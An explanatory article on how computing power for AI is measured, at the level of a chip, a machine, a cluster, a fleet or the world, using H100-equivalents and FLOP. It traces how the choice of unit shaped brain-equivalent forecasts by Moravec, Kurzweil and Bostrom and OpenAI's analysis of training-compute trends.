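# Chip, machine, cluster or world: the unit of computing power in AI forecasts and regulation

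## What is being counted: a chip, a machine, a cluster or the world?

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of hardware to do arithmetic. AI systems need enormous amounts of it, first when a developer builds a model and again whenever someone uses it. Compute is one of the three main inputs to progress in AI, along with data and better algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a 2021 primer, describes it as probably the easiest of the three to quantify. Forecasters have used it since the 1970s to estimate when machines might match the human brain. Regulators use it too. US export rules restrict the sale of chips above a certain speed, and several governments impose obligations on developers whose models take more than a set amount of computing to train.

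The choice of unit can change the date of a milestone by years. One such milestone is computing power equal to one million H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, made by the American firm Nvidia. Chips sold worldwide reached that total by about the autumn of 2023, according to quarterly estimates in *AI chip production*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had the use of fewer than 400,000 H100s' worth at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later, so it passed one million during 2025. No single data center had reached one million by the end of May 2026, when the largest had the equivalent of about 760,000. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 in Tennessee to be the first, at the start of July. A 2022 forecast that AI would have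 a million H100s' worth of computing power by the end of 2024 would therefore have been right for the world as a whole but wrong for OpenAI and for any single data center.

Three years is a small spread compared with older forecasts, which differ by decades when one author had a personal computer in mind and another the largest supercomputer.

### From one chip to all of them

A chip is one processor package sold as a unit, such as an H100. A machine is one computer that its owner buys and runs as a unit, such as a personal computer, a server or a rack of tightly linked chips. The distinction used to matter little, but it matters more now because Nvidia's standard H100 server holds eight chips, and its NVL72, a common product of the following generation, holds 72 chips in one rack.

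A cluster is many machines on a network fast enough for them to share one job. A site is one data center campus. Epoch AI warns that the two are not always the same, though many people treat them as if they were. An operator may divide one campus among several jobs, even if a single network connects all its servers. A developer may also join several campuses into one cluster, though this was still uncommon in mid-2026 and nobody had shown it at the largest scale.

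A fleet is all the chips that one developer uses, at any number of sites, whether it owns or rents them. It can be much larger or smaller than the stock of chips the company owns. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google owned the equivalent of roughly five million H100s at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but much of that went to cloud customers and to products such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the part of the company that develops its leading models, used the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s.

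The world stock, finally, is all the AI chips in existence or, more narrowly, all those in operation.

### Work and speed

A training run is the continuous job that produces one model. Its size is an amount of work, whereas the items listed above are quantities of hardware. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The unit of speed is the FLOP/s, the number of such operations that hardware can do in a second. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares the amount of work to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle.

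During training, the developer's software runs a model on huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests or do work. A developer trains each model once, then runs inference for as long as the model has users. It also uses a great deal of computing power on experiments that never become a product. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The size of a developer's fleet of chips is therefore a bad proxy for the size of a training run. A developer with a million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs at the same time on the scale of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

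A chip's peak speed is the figure on its specification sheet. No real job reaches it, and the share of peak speed that a job achieves is called utilization. A computer has logic circuits that do the arithmetic, memory that holds the numbers, and connections that carry numbers between the two and from chip to chip. The logic is usually the fastest part, so it is idle much of the time until numbers arrive.

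These terms combine into a simple identity:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each (FLOP/s) × utilization × time (seconds)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, so a cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, a common assumption for large runs and the one used in *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, the cluster achieves 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it performs roughly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

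That is a realistic size. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The cluster in the example would take about 145 days to complete that run.

Because the identity is a product, very different projects can reach the same total. Twice as many chips would finish the run in 45 days, and a quarter as many would take about a year. A reader therefore can't work out the hardware from a FLOP total without knowing how long the run lasted. The FLOP is also not quite a fixed unit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that halving the number of bits in each number doubles a chip's speed. The same cluster working with 8-bit numbers could therefore perform 6 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 90 days if utilization held up, but each operation would be less precise.

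### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to be very useful. Most of the figures above are therefore in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100 (1,979 trillion operations per second) and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 comes to about 2.3 H100-equivalents, Nvidia's older A100 to about 0.3, and the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to 0.15. For chips without 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds. The choice of format seldom changes the ratio between two chips much.

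Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy based on on-paper specifications. It measures the logic but ignores the memory and the connections, which is a serious omission, especially for inference.

The H200, Nvidia's successor to the H100, counts as exactly one H100-equivalent because its arithmetic is no faster. But it has 141 gigabytes of memory where the H100 has 80, and it can read 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. A calculation in *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* shows how much memory speed matters. It puts a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 20 H100s. To generate one token, a word or a fragment of one, the chips must do about 3.2 trillion operations, which would take 0.05 milliseconds at peak speed. They must also read every parameter from memory, 1.6 terabytes in all, which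 takes about 27 milliseconds. The chips therefore run at only 0.2% of their peak arithmetic speed (0.3% using Epoch AI's lower figure for the peak). Operators reduce this problem by handling many users' requests in one pass, so that a single reading of the memory serves all of them. Even so, a chip with faster memory can be worth a good deal more than its H100-equivalent rating.

The measure also leaves out 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B200 can work with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 cannot, and then reaches 9,000 trillion operations per second. That is four and a half times the H100's best speed, but in the 8-bit comparison the B200 counts for only about half as much. The measure doesn't reflect how chips are arranged either. One phase of inference strains the logic and another strains the memory, and a design that Nvidia announced in 2025 uses separate groups of chips for each. *The case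 for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that this raises utilization significantly without changing the hardware's peak speed.

In November 2026 Epoch AI measured the whole gap with a new index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew by a factor of 4.6 over a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6. A forecaster who used H100-equivalents to estimate how many AI agents the world can run would have been off by a factor of 1.8 after twelve months. H100-equivalents are a more reliable measure of the size of training runs, because arithmetic takes up a much larger share of the time in training.

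### Sizes at the end of 2025

With these reservations, H100-equivalents can be used to compare the levels. The sizes in the table are Epoch AI's estimates or follow directly from them. The last column shows the calculated time each would need for the 3 × 10^26 FLOP of the worked example if all its chips could share the job at 40% utilization, which nobody has managed at the scale of the bottom rows.

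| Level | Example | H100-equivalents | Time for 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | One H100 | 1 | about 25,000 years |
| Machine | One NVL72 rack | about 180 | about 135 years |
| Site | New Carlisle, Indiana, then the largest | about 470,000 | 19 days |
| Fleet | OpenAI | about 1.7 million | 5 days |
| World stock, operating | All AI chips in use | about 16 million | 14 hours |
| World stock, sold | All AI chips delivered | about 20 million | 11 hours |

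Clusters are missing because Epoch AI estimates sites, and outsiders rarely know how much of a site is working on one job.

The figures for anything larger than a single machine are estimates. For sites, Epoch AI works from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects its figures for the record holders to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth four times out of five. New Carlisle, a site that Amazon built and Anthropic uses, has about 700,000 of Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and no H100s, but its computing power is given as 470,000 H100-equivalents.

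The figure for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosure that it was using about 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year mirrored the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and divides the capacity by the power those chips draw in a typical server. The result is 1.74 million, with a 90% range from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, is 1.64 million. The two methods have different weaknesses but agree closely, which makes this one of the better-supported numbers in the table.

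The world total is less certain. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million, and by May the organization's figure for the end of 2025 had risen to about 20 million. That figure covers chips sold by the five largest designers, including those already retired and those not yet installed. About 16 million were operating at the end of the year if installation takes three months, but only 12 million if it takes six. The same amount of OpenAI computing power is therefore 9% of the total sold, 11% of the total operating under the first assumption, or 15% under the second. The five designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by the end of 2025, but the two totals match only because the weaker chips happened to offset the stronger ones.

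### Three things to forecast

A forecaster may want to know what the best model can do, how many copies of it can run, or who can afford one.

For the first, the natural quantity is the size of the largest training run, which depends on the biggest cluster a developer can assemble and how many months it is willing to devote that cluster to the run. The world's stock of chips has little direct effect on this, since most of those chips belong to others and are being used for other things.

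The number of copies of a model that can run depends on the fleet, or on the world stock if several companies run the model. Twenty H100s have 1.6 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold one copy of the model with 1.6 trillion parameters in the example. A fleet of 1.7 million H100s could hold about 85,000 copies if it did nothing else, and 16 million could hold 800,000, each serving many users at once. This is already a practical limit. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them.

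Whether a university or a mid-sized company can afford a copy depends on the price of chips and machines. At the H100's release price of $34,000, the twenty chips in the example cost $680,000, not including the servers around them. Training a rival model requires a far larger budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the hardware of the first Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster in March 2025, cost about $7 billion.

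## Why did forecasts of a brain-sized computer give such different dates?

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, spent three decades forecasting when computers would match the human brain. In the mid-1970s he expected the hardware within about ten years. By the late 1990s he expected it around 2030. He had raised his estimate of the brain's power, but the date changed mostly because he first had in mind a national project costing billions of dollars and later a $1,000 personal computer.

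### From the retina to the whole brain

A forecast of this kind starts from a brain-equivalent estimate, a guess at the operations per second needed to match a human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibers, each of which signals changes in light, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina makes these million detections about ten times a second, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of speed) to match it. The brain has about 100,000 times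 the volume of the retina, so Moravec multiplied 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 and got 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec's figure for the brain allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of groups of a thousand neurons without simulating each neuron. He checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction independently.

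The doubtful step in Moravec's estimate is the extrapolation from the retina to the whole brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg pointed out that the retina is unusually regular and highly optimized. His rough count, based on signals between columns of neurons in the cortex, came to 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting signals measures the brain's activity, not the useful computation that results. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computation for its size than other brain tissue, so his figure could be too high or too low.

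### Four forecasts by one man

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recounted how his expectations had changed. The table follows his account, and its first two dates are calculated from his estimates of "about ten years" and "about 20 years".

| Time of forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | Apollo-scale project, a few billion dollars | mid-1980s |
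| Late 1970s | 10^12 | One supercomputer | late 1990s |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

In 1974 Moravec imagined a government effort like the moon program to wire together a million of the new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, and he hoped instead for a machine like those in the weapons laboratories. His estimate of the brain's computing power had not changed, so the smaller budget accounted for the whole delay of about fifteen years in his forecast.

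By the mid-1980s he thought it unlikely that even a supercomputer would be used for AI. He redid his estimate of the brain's computing power, using the retina for the first time, and it rose tenfold. In the 1990s he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons, which raised the estimate tenfold again, and he cut the price of the machine by a factor of ten. A dollar now had to buy a hundred times as much computing as in the previous forecast. Yet the date hardly moved, because new data showed that computing was getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

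### A formula for the gap

If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles at a steady rate, anyone with a small budget has to wait until prices have fallen far enough to make up the difference:

gap in years = log2(larger budget ÷ smaller budget) × doubling time

Moravec's 1998 paper compares a $20 million supercomputer with a $1,000 home computer, a price ratio of 20,000, or 14.3 doublings. The home computer therefore reaches any given speed 14 years after the supercomputer if price-performance doubles every year, and 29 years after if it doubles every two years. The estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't affect this gap because it shifts both dates equally. A tenfold higher estimate delays each date by 3.3 doublings, the same delay as a tenfold smaller budget.

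If "a few billion dollars" means three billion, Moravec's budget for the machine halved 21.5 times between 1974 and the 1990s, while his estimate of the brain's computing power doubled 6.6 times. The choice of machine therefore accounts for about three quarters of the extra progress his later forecast required.

Moravec sometimes gave dates for two machines at once. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he expected 10^13 operations per second before 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. Someone who remembers only one of these dates could therefore say that he predicted a brain-sized computer for either 2010 or 2030. The supercomputer's price is 10,000 times higher, a difference of 13.3 doublings, so he was assuming that computing power per dollar would double about every 18 months, as it did in the 1980s.

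The formula works only if a dollar buys about the same speed in a large machine as in a small one. This was roughly true in 1998, when supercomputers costing tens of millions of dollars did a few million MIPS and AI researchers got about 500 MIPS from computers costing a few thousand. The formula also depends on accurate prices, and Moravec's earliest forecast failed because its prices were wrong. That forecast, in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec 1976), was bolder than he later remembered. He put the brain at about a million times the power of a PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and priced a nearly comparable small computer at $1,000, so a million of them would have cost $1 billion. He expected prices to fall a thousandfold in ten years, which would bring the cost down to $1 million by 1986.

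Moravec's later figures show how far off this was. The PDP-10 delivered just under 1 MIPS, and he wrote in 1998 that 1 MIPS had cost $1,000 in 1990, not in 1976. Computing power doubled every two years in the 1970s and every 18 months in the 1980s, so it grew by a factor of 64 from 1976 to 1986, not 1,000. The forecast would have been wrong even with a better estimate of the brain's computing power.

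### The same question with other machines

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the $1,000 computer his standard unit. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Before 1950 this speed doubled every three years. The doubling time then fell to two years and later to one, and he expected it to keep shrinking. A post on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way, *Ray Kurzweil* (2004), lists the resulting dates. One human brain's worth of computing would cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037. The computing power of the whole human race would cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059. A fall from $1,000 to one cent takes 16.6 doublings, so the first pair of dates implies a doubling every ten months and the second pair one every seven. Kurzweil's brain estimate was 2 × 10^16 operations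 per second, 200 times Moravec's, but his date was a few years earlier because he assumed faster doublings.

Kurzweil's best-known date, 2045 for the "singularity", when technological change becomes too rapid for people to follow, depends on a different unit. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, traces the date to the world's yearly production of computing power. Kurzweil assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030. He expected each year's new hardware to match all living human brains in the early 2030s and to be a billion times more powerful than that in the mid-2040s. He put the singularity at the second point, but AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the first would not already be disruptive. Kurzweil also compared one year's output with all living brains, when the natural comparison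 is with all the computers then in use, though this matters less because hardware lasts only a few years.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom based his forecast on the world's best supercomputer. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound for the brain. For an upper bound, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the result to 10^17. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If their speed doubled every 12 or 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

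Bostrom recognized that AI researchers did not have these computers, so he allowed up to ten more years for leading AI laboratories to catch up. By the formula, a ten-year lag at his doubling times means a budget 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The supercomputer he priced cost $94 million, so the laboratory he had in mind could spend about $100,000 to $1 million on its computer. In a postscript of 2000, he said his unit was the computing power that a sum such as $100 million can buy, not the speed of a single processor.

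In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain in software, Sandberg and Bostrom fixed the budget at $1 million and varied the price trend. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces some of their dates. Simulating a brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, which $1 million would buy in 2042 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers, or in 2019 if they followed the faster trend for supercomputers. Including the cells' chemistry raised the requirement to 10^25 FLOP/s and moved the dates to 2087 and 2044. For a billion-dollar project, the roadmap subtracts 19 years on the slower trend and 11 on the faster one, because a thousand times the budget buys a thousand times the computing power, which would otherwise take about ten doublings of 1.9 or 1.1 years each.

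The faster trend overstated how quickly computing power per dollar would grow. Sandberg and Bostrom had few prices for supercomputers, so they took the price of one machine and assumed that value for money would improve as quickly as the speed of the world's top machines. But those machines had been getting faster partly because they contained more and more processors, and a buyer with a fixed $1 million can't add processors at that rate. The 2019 date proved too early. When Nvidia released the H100 in 2022, $1 million bought 29 of them, with a combined peak of about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the requirement even in 16-bit arithmetic.

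Estimates of the brain's computing power could in principle affect the forecast date more than any choice of machine. AI Impacts found published figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a range of 53 doublings. But Moravec's 10^14 and Bostrom's upper bound of 10^17 are about ten doublings apart, fewer than the 14.3 doublings in price between a $1,000 computer and a $20 million one.

### Why AI stood still while computers improved

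Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, also used budgets to explain the slow progress of AI before 1990. In the mid-1960s, when American defense money was plentiful, researchers ran their programs on computers costing $10 million. They could afford only $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. All of these machines delivered about 1 MIPS. Moravec wrote that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a single AI program hardly changed.

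By the same formula, a fall in the price of a machine from $10 million to $1,000 cancels 13.3 doublings, or about 25 years of progress at the pace of the time. The gains had gone into giving more people their own computers. By 1990 machines were so cheap that there was little reason to cut prices further, and from then on every improvement increased the power available to each program. AI researchers had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of Moravec's chart, puts the figure at 1,000 in 2000.

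Much larger computers existed throughout. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, noted that the biggest scientific machines were about 100 times as fast as the PDP-10. They therefore fell short of the brain by a factor of ten thousand, compared with a million for the PDP-10. Computer companies gave chess programmers time on such machines because they liked the publicity. In 1977 a chess program running on a computer about 20 times as fast as those used before won the Minnesota Open against strong human players. Chess programs kept improving during the decades when the rest of AI had 1 MIPS, and Moravec regarded this as evidence that hardware had held back the rest of the field.

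John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more power, and thought that existing computers might be enough with the right programs. McCarthy also argued that if raw power was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-quality vision on a single picture, though very slowly. On Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the human visual system does to one image in about 160,000 seconds, or two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

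Moravec's 1978 essay suggests that the dates differ partly because a computer fast enough to run the right program may be too slow for finding it, which takes a great many runs. His robot's vision program needed several minutes for each image, and he often had to process tens of images to find out whether a change had helped.

### The median machine or the largest?

Hanson, an economist, asked which computers AI progress depends on. If it depends on the median researcher's machine, then funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the largest machine available to any researcher, then Moravec had to show what that machine was between 1960 and 1990. Hanson mentioned the Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors and was owned by some AI laboratories. In Moravec's own trial, though, it had performed only about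 as well as two desktop workstations.

Moravec replied that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the remaining 1% would multiply the computing power of each by 100, putting them about seven years ahead. But he thought the political fallout would probably cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson answered that by Moravec's logic this would still be worthwhile, since the few surviving sites would each have ten times as much computing power as before.

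Moravec then built a small model in which a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a standard computer with its support. The computer runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, full AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year.

| Researchers | Hardware budget for each, per year | Hardware sufficient for full AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | year 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | year 19 |
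| 125 | $800,000 | year 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | year 14 |

Each line divides the same $100 million of hardware among fewer people. Moravec didn't add the saved salaries to the hardware budget, but doing so would bring the dates forward by a year at most. Cutting the researchers from a thousand to ten therefore gains six years, if the ten can do in 14 years what the thousand would have done in 20. Moravec didn't believe they could, because he thought AI research, like evolution, advances by trial and error, and ten people could not make enough trials. Even if they succeeded, their AI would cost $10 million a year to run, and most people would have to wait several more years to afford one.

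The model gives a date for the hardware and assumes that the programs will be ready. Hanson pointed out that it lacked the number of trials needed and a rule for how the rate of successful trials depends on both researchers and machines. If adding people caused no loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither man had numbers for such a rule, so the exchange didn't settle how far a few large machines can replace many small ones. Hanson also raised the choice between median and maximum but offered no evidence for either.

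Hanson also suspected that Moravec had picked his examples from one side of the field. Chess, speech and image recognition had improved along with hardware, but many AI researchers had avoided them because they seemed to need so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems where they thought the obstacle was how little a program knew. Moravec answered that intelligence needs both processing power and vast knowledge. Processing power and knowledge are less separate than Hanson supposed, because developers now use computing power to extract knowledge from text instead of having people write it down as rules.

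### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's forecasts for large machines did well. In the late 1970s he expected a supercomputer with 10^12 operations per second in about twenty years, and the record holder of December 1997 exceeded that. In *Mind Children* he expected a 10^13 machine before 2010 for $10 million, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had built one by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed his final figure of 10^14 by October 2005, when Bostrom recorded its speed as 2.6 × 10^14. That date was also within Bostrom's own range of 2004 to 2008.

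No single chip reached the speed expected of a brain-sized computer until 2017, when Nvidia's V100 could do about 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second, but only in 16-bit arithmetic on circuits designed for AI.

The date for a $1,000 machine depends on what counts as an operation. Kurzweil told Science Friday that a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations per second, while David Honigmann's review of Kurzweil's 2024 book gives 48 billion. A thousand dollars would then buy either 1.35 × 10^14 or 4.8 × 10^13, one above and one below Moravec's estimate of 10^14 for the brain. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card passed 10^14 in January 2025, but it cost $1,999 without the rest of the computer. Moravec's forecast of "before 2030" is likely to be right or nearly so, and Grace (2015) found hardware prices in line with his estimates. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was too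 high by a factor of 150 to 400, because he had put the brain at 2 × 10^16.

Two things make the modern machines look better than they are by Moravec's standards. He took his MIPS figures from benchmark programs that also tested memory, while those for the V100 and the RTX 5090 are peak speeds. He also expected a brain-sized computer to have 100 million megabytes of memory, reasoning that computers had always had about one megabyte per MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less.

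Human-level AI did not arrive with brain-sized supercomputers. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported no dramatic breakthrough. One reason is that these forecasts all estimated the speed needed to run a mind, not the computation needed to train one. A computer doing 10^14 operations per second would take about 160,000 years to train Grok 4.

The other premise that failed was economic: that nobody would use a supercomputer to make an artificial person. Moravec wrote in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were "within striking distance" of the brain, but he saw no reason to tie up $20 million to make one artificial person when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. He thought machines with human abilities would make sense only when their hardware cost about $1,000. David Villa, another of the commentators, asked why the money would be wasted, since a slightly larger sum might produce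 a machine smarter than people, which could then design cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the true cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, that nobody outside a small circle expected it to pay off, and that he preferred to wait for prices to fall.

Moravec compared one machine with one worker. But a developer can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and each copy can serve many people. If 20,000 customers share the cost of a $20 million computer, each pays $1,000 without the 14.3 doublings that Moravec was waiting for. Users can also share the cost of running the model. If 680 users split the $680,000 for twenty H100s, each pays $1,000.

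Moravec made most of this argument in the same paper. He noted that robots, unlike animals, can pass their skills from one to another. He predicted that "big computers at the factory" would process large training sets and copy the results into great numbers of robots with modest processors. He guessed that the factory machine might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s trains a model that can run on 20 of them, the cluster has 5,000 times the power of the hardware that runs the model. But each of Moravec's robots carried its own processor, so when robots could become common still depended on the price of a small computer. He did not consider that thousands of customers might take turns using a large computer over a network.

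He did expect commercial competition to bring in far more money than any government program, though he thought household robots would be the reason. The $7 billion of hardware in the first Colossus was 350 times the sum he had considered extravagant in 1998. That increase adds another 8.5 doublings, which a forecaster could not have predicted from chip prices.

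## Why did chip trends fail to predict the growth of training runs?

After 2012, developers used many more chips for each training run and ran them for longer, so the amount of computing in the largest runs grew about 300,000-fold in five years. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would alone have increased it only six- or sevenfold. Extending the new trend without considering who would pay for it risked the opposite mistake of predicting too much growth.

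### OpenAI's choice of unit

In May 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much computing had gone into well-known AI results. It measured the computing used to train a single model, because OpenAI thought this number was the most likely to track how powerful the best models are. OpenAI considered and rejected two alternatives, the speed of a single GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip most AI developers use) and the capacity of the biggest data center. A huge data center did not imply a huge training run, because hardware and training methods both limited how many chips could usefully work on one model.

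OpenAI estimated the computation used in each training run in two ways. If a paper described its model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications needed for one training example and multiplied them by the number of examples. Otherwise it worked from the chips used and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at 33% of their peak speed. Where it could, it used both methods as a check, and it aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that made deep learning popular, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that does 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

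AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was at the other end of the series. Training it took nearly 1,900 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI's trend line through the results doubled every 3.4 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The company attributed some of this growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them.

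### AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search

Readers can check this explanation for individual results using OpenAI's published calculations. Neural Architecture Search, a 2016 Google project, used computing power to design neural networks automatically.

| | AlexNet | Neural Architecture Search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | 2 | 800 | 400 |
| Peak speed of each (teraFLOP/s) | 1.58 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
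| Days | 5.5 | 28 | 5.1 |
| Assumed utilization | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| Petaflop/s-days | about 0.006 | 31 | about 5,400 |

Of the 12.4 doublings in total, 8.6 came from using more chips, 2.3 from running them longer and only 1.4 from faster chips. Someone who had predicted the speed of the 2016 project's GPUs exactly, but assumed that the number of chips and the running time would stay the same, would have underestimated the computing it used by a factor of 2,000.

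But the second entry covers 12,800 separate networks, which the project trained and compared to find the best design. Each took about 0.002 petaflop/s-days, less than half as much as AlexNet, so on a strict reading of OpenAI's unit, computing per model had fallen. The 800 GPUs could work at the same time because the networks did not depend on each other. AlphaGo Zero also fits the unit only loosely, since most of its computing went into playing games to generate training data. OpenAI was in effect measuring the computing behind one result, which is still sensible, but that amount can grow very quickly when researchers find a task that splits easily into independent pieces.

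### Fifty years of doublings and thirty years of 1 MIPS

OpenAI later extended the series back to 1959 and found that the computing used for headline results had doubled about every two years until 2012. This is roughly the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The finding seems to contradict Moravec, who wrote that AI programs were limited to computers of about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990.

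Both can be right, because Moravec described the speed of a typical researcher's computer, while OpenAI measured the total work behind a few prominent results. Doubling every two years from 1960 to 1990 multiplies the work by about 33,000. A researcher could get that increase without a faster computer by running a program for nine hours instead of one second. Researchers with prominent results may also have had faster machines than their colleagues, as the chess programmers did. OpenAI also looked only at systems that learn, while many AI programs of the time followed rules that people had written.

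The data are too thin to show how much each of these factors mattered. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in its older estimates. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar doubling time of 21 months, but had only 19 systems for the period from 1952 to 2010.

### Who would pay?

After 2012, training runs grew much faster than chips improved, so developers had to spend more on them. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long they could keep doing so. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. The computing used in the largest runs was growing about tenfold a year, while its price fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

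By Carey's estimate, a company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent ten times as much, $200 billion or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. New hardware that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so Carey put the outer limit at ten. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology, but by Carey's figures private companies would have dropped out before then.

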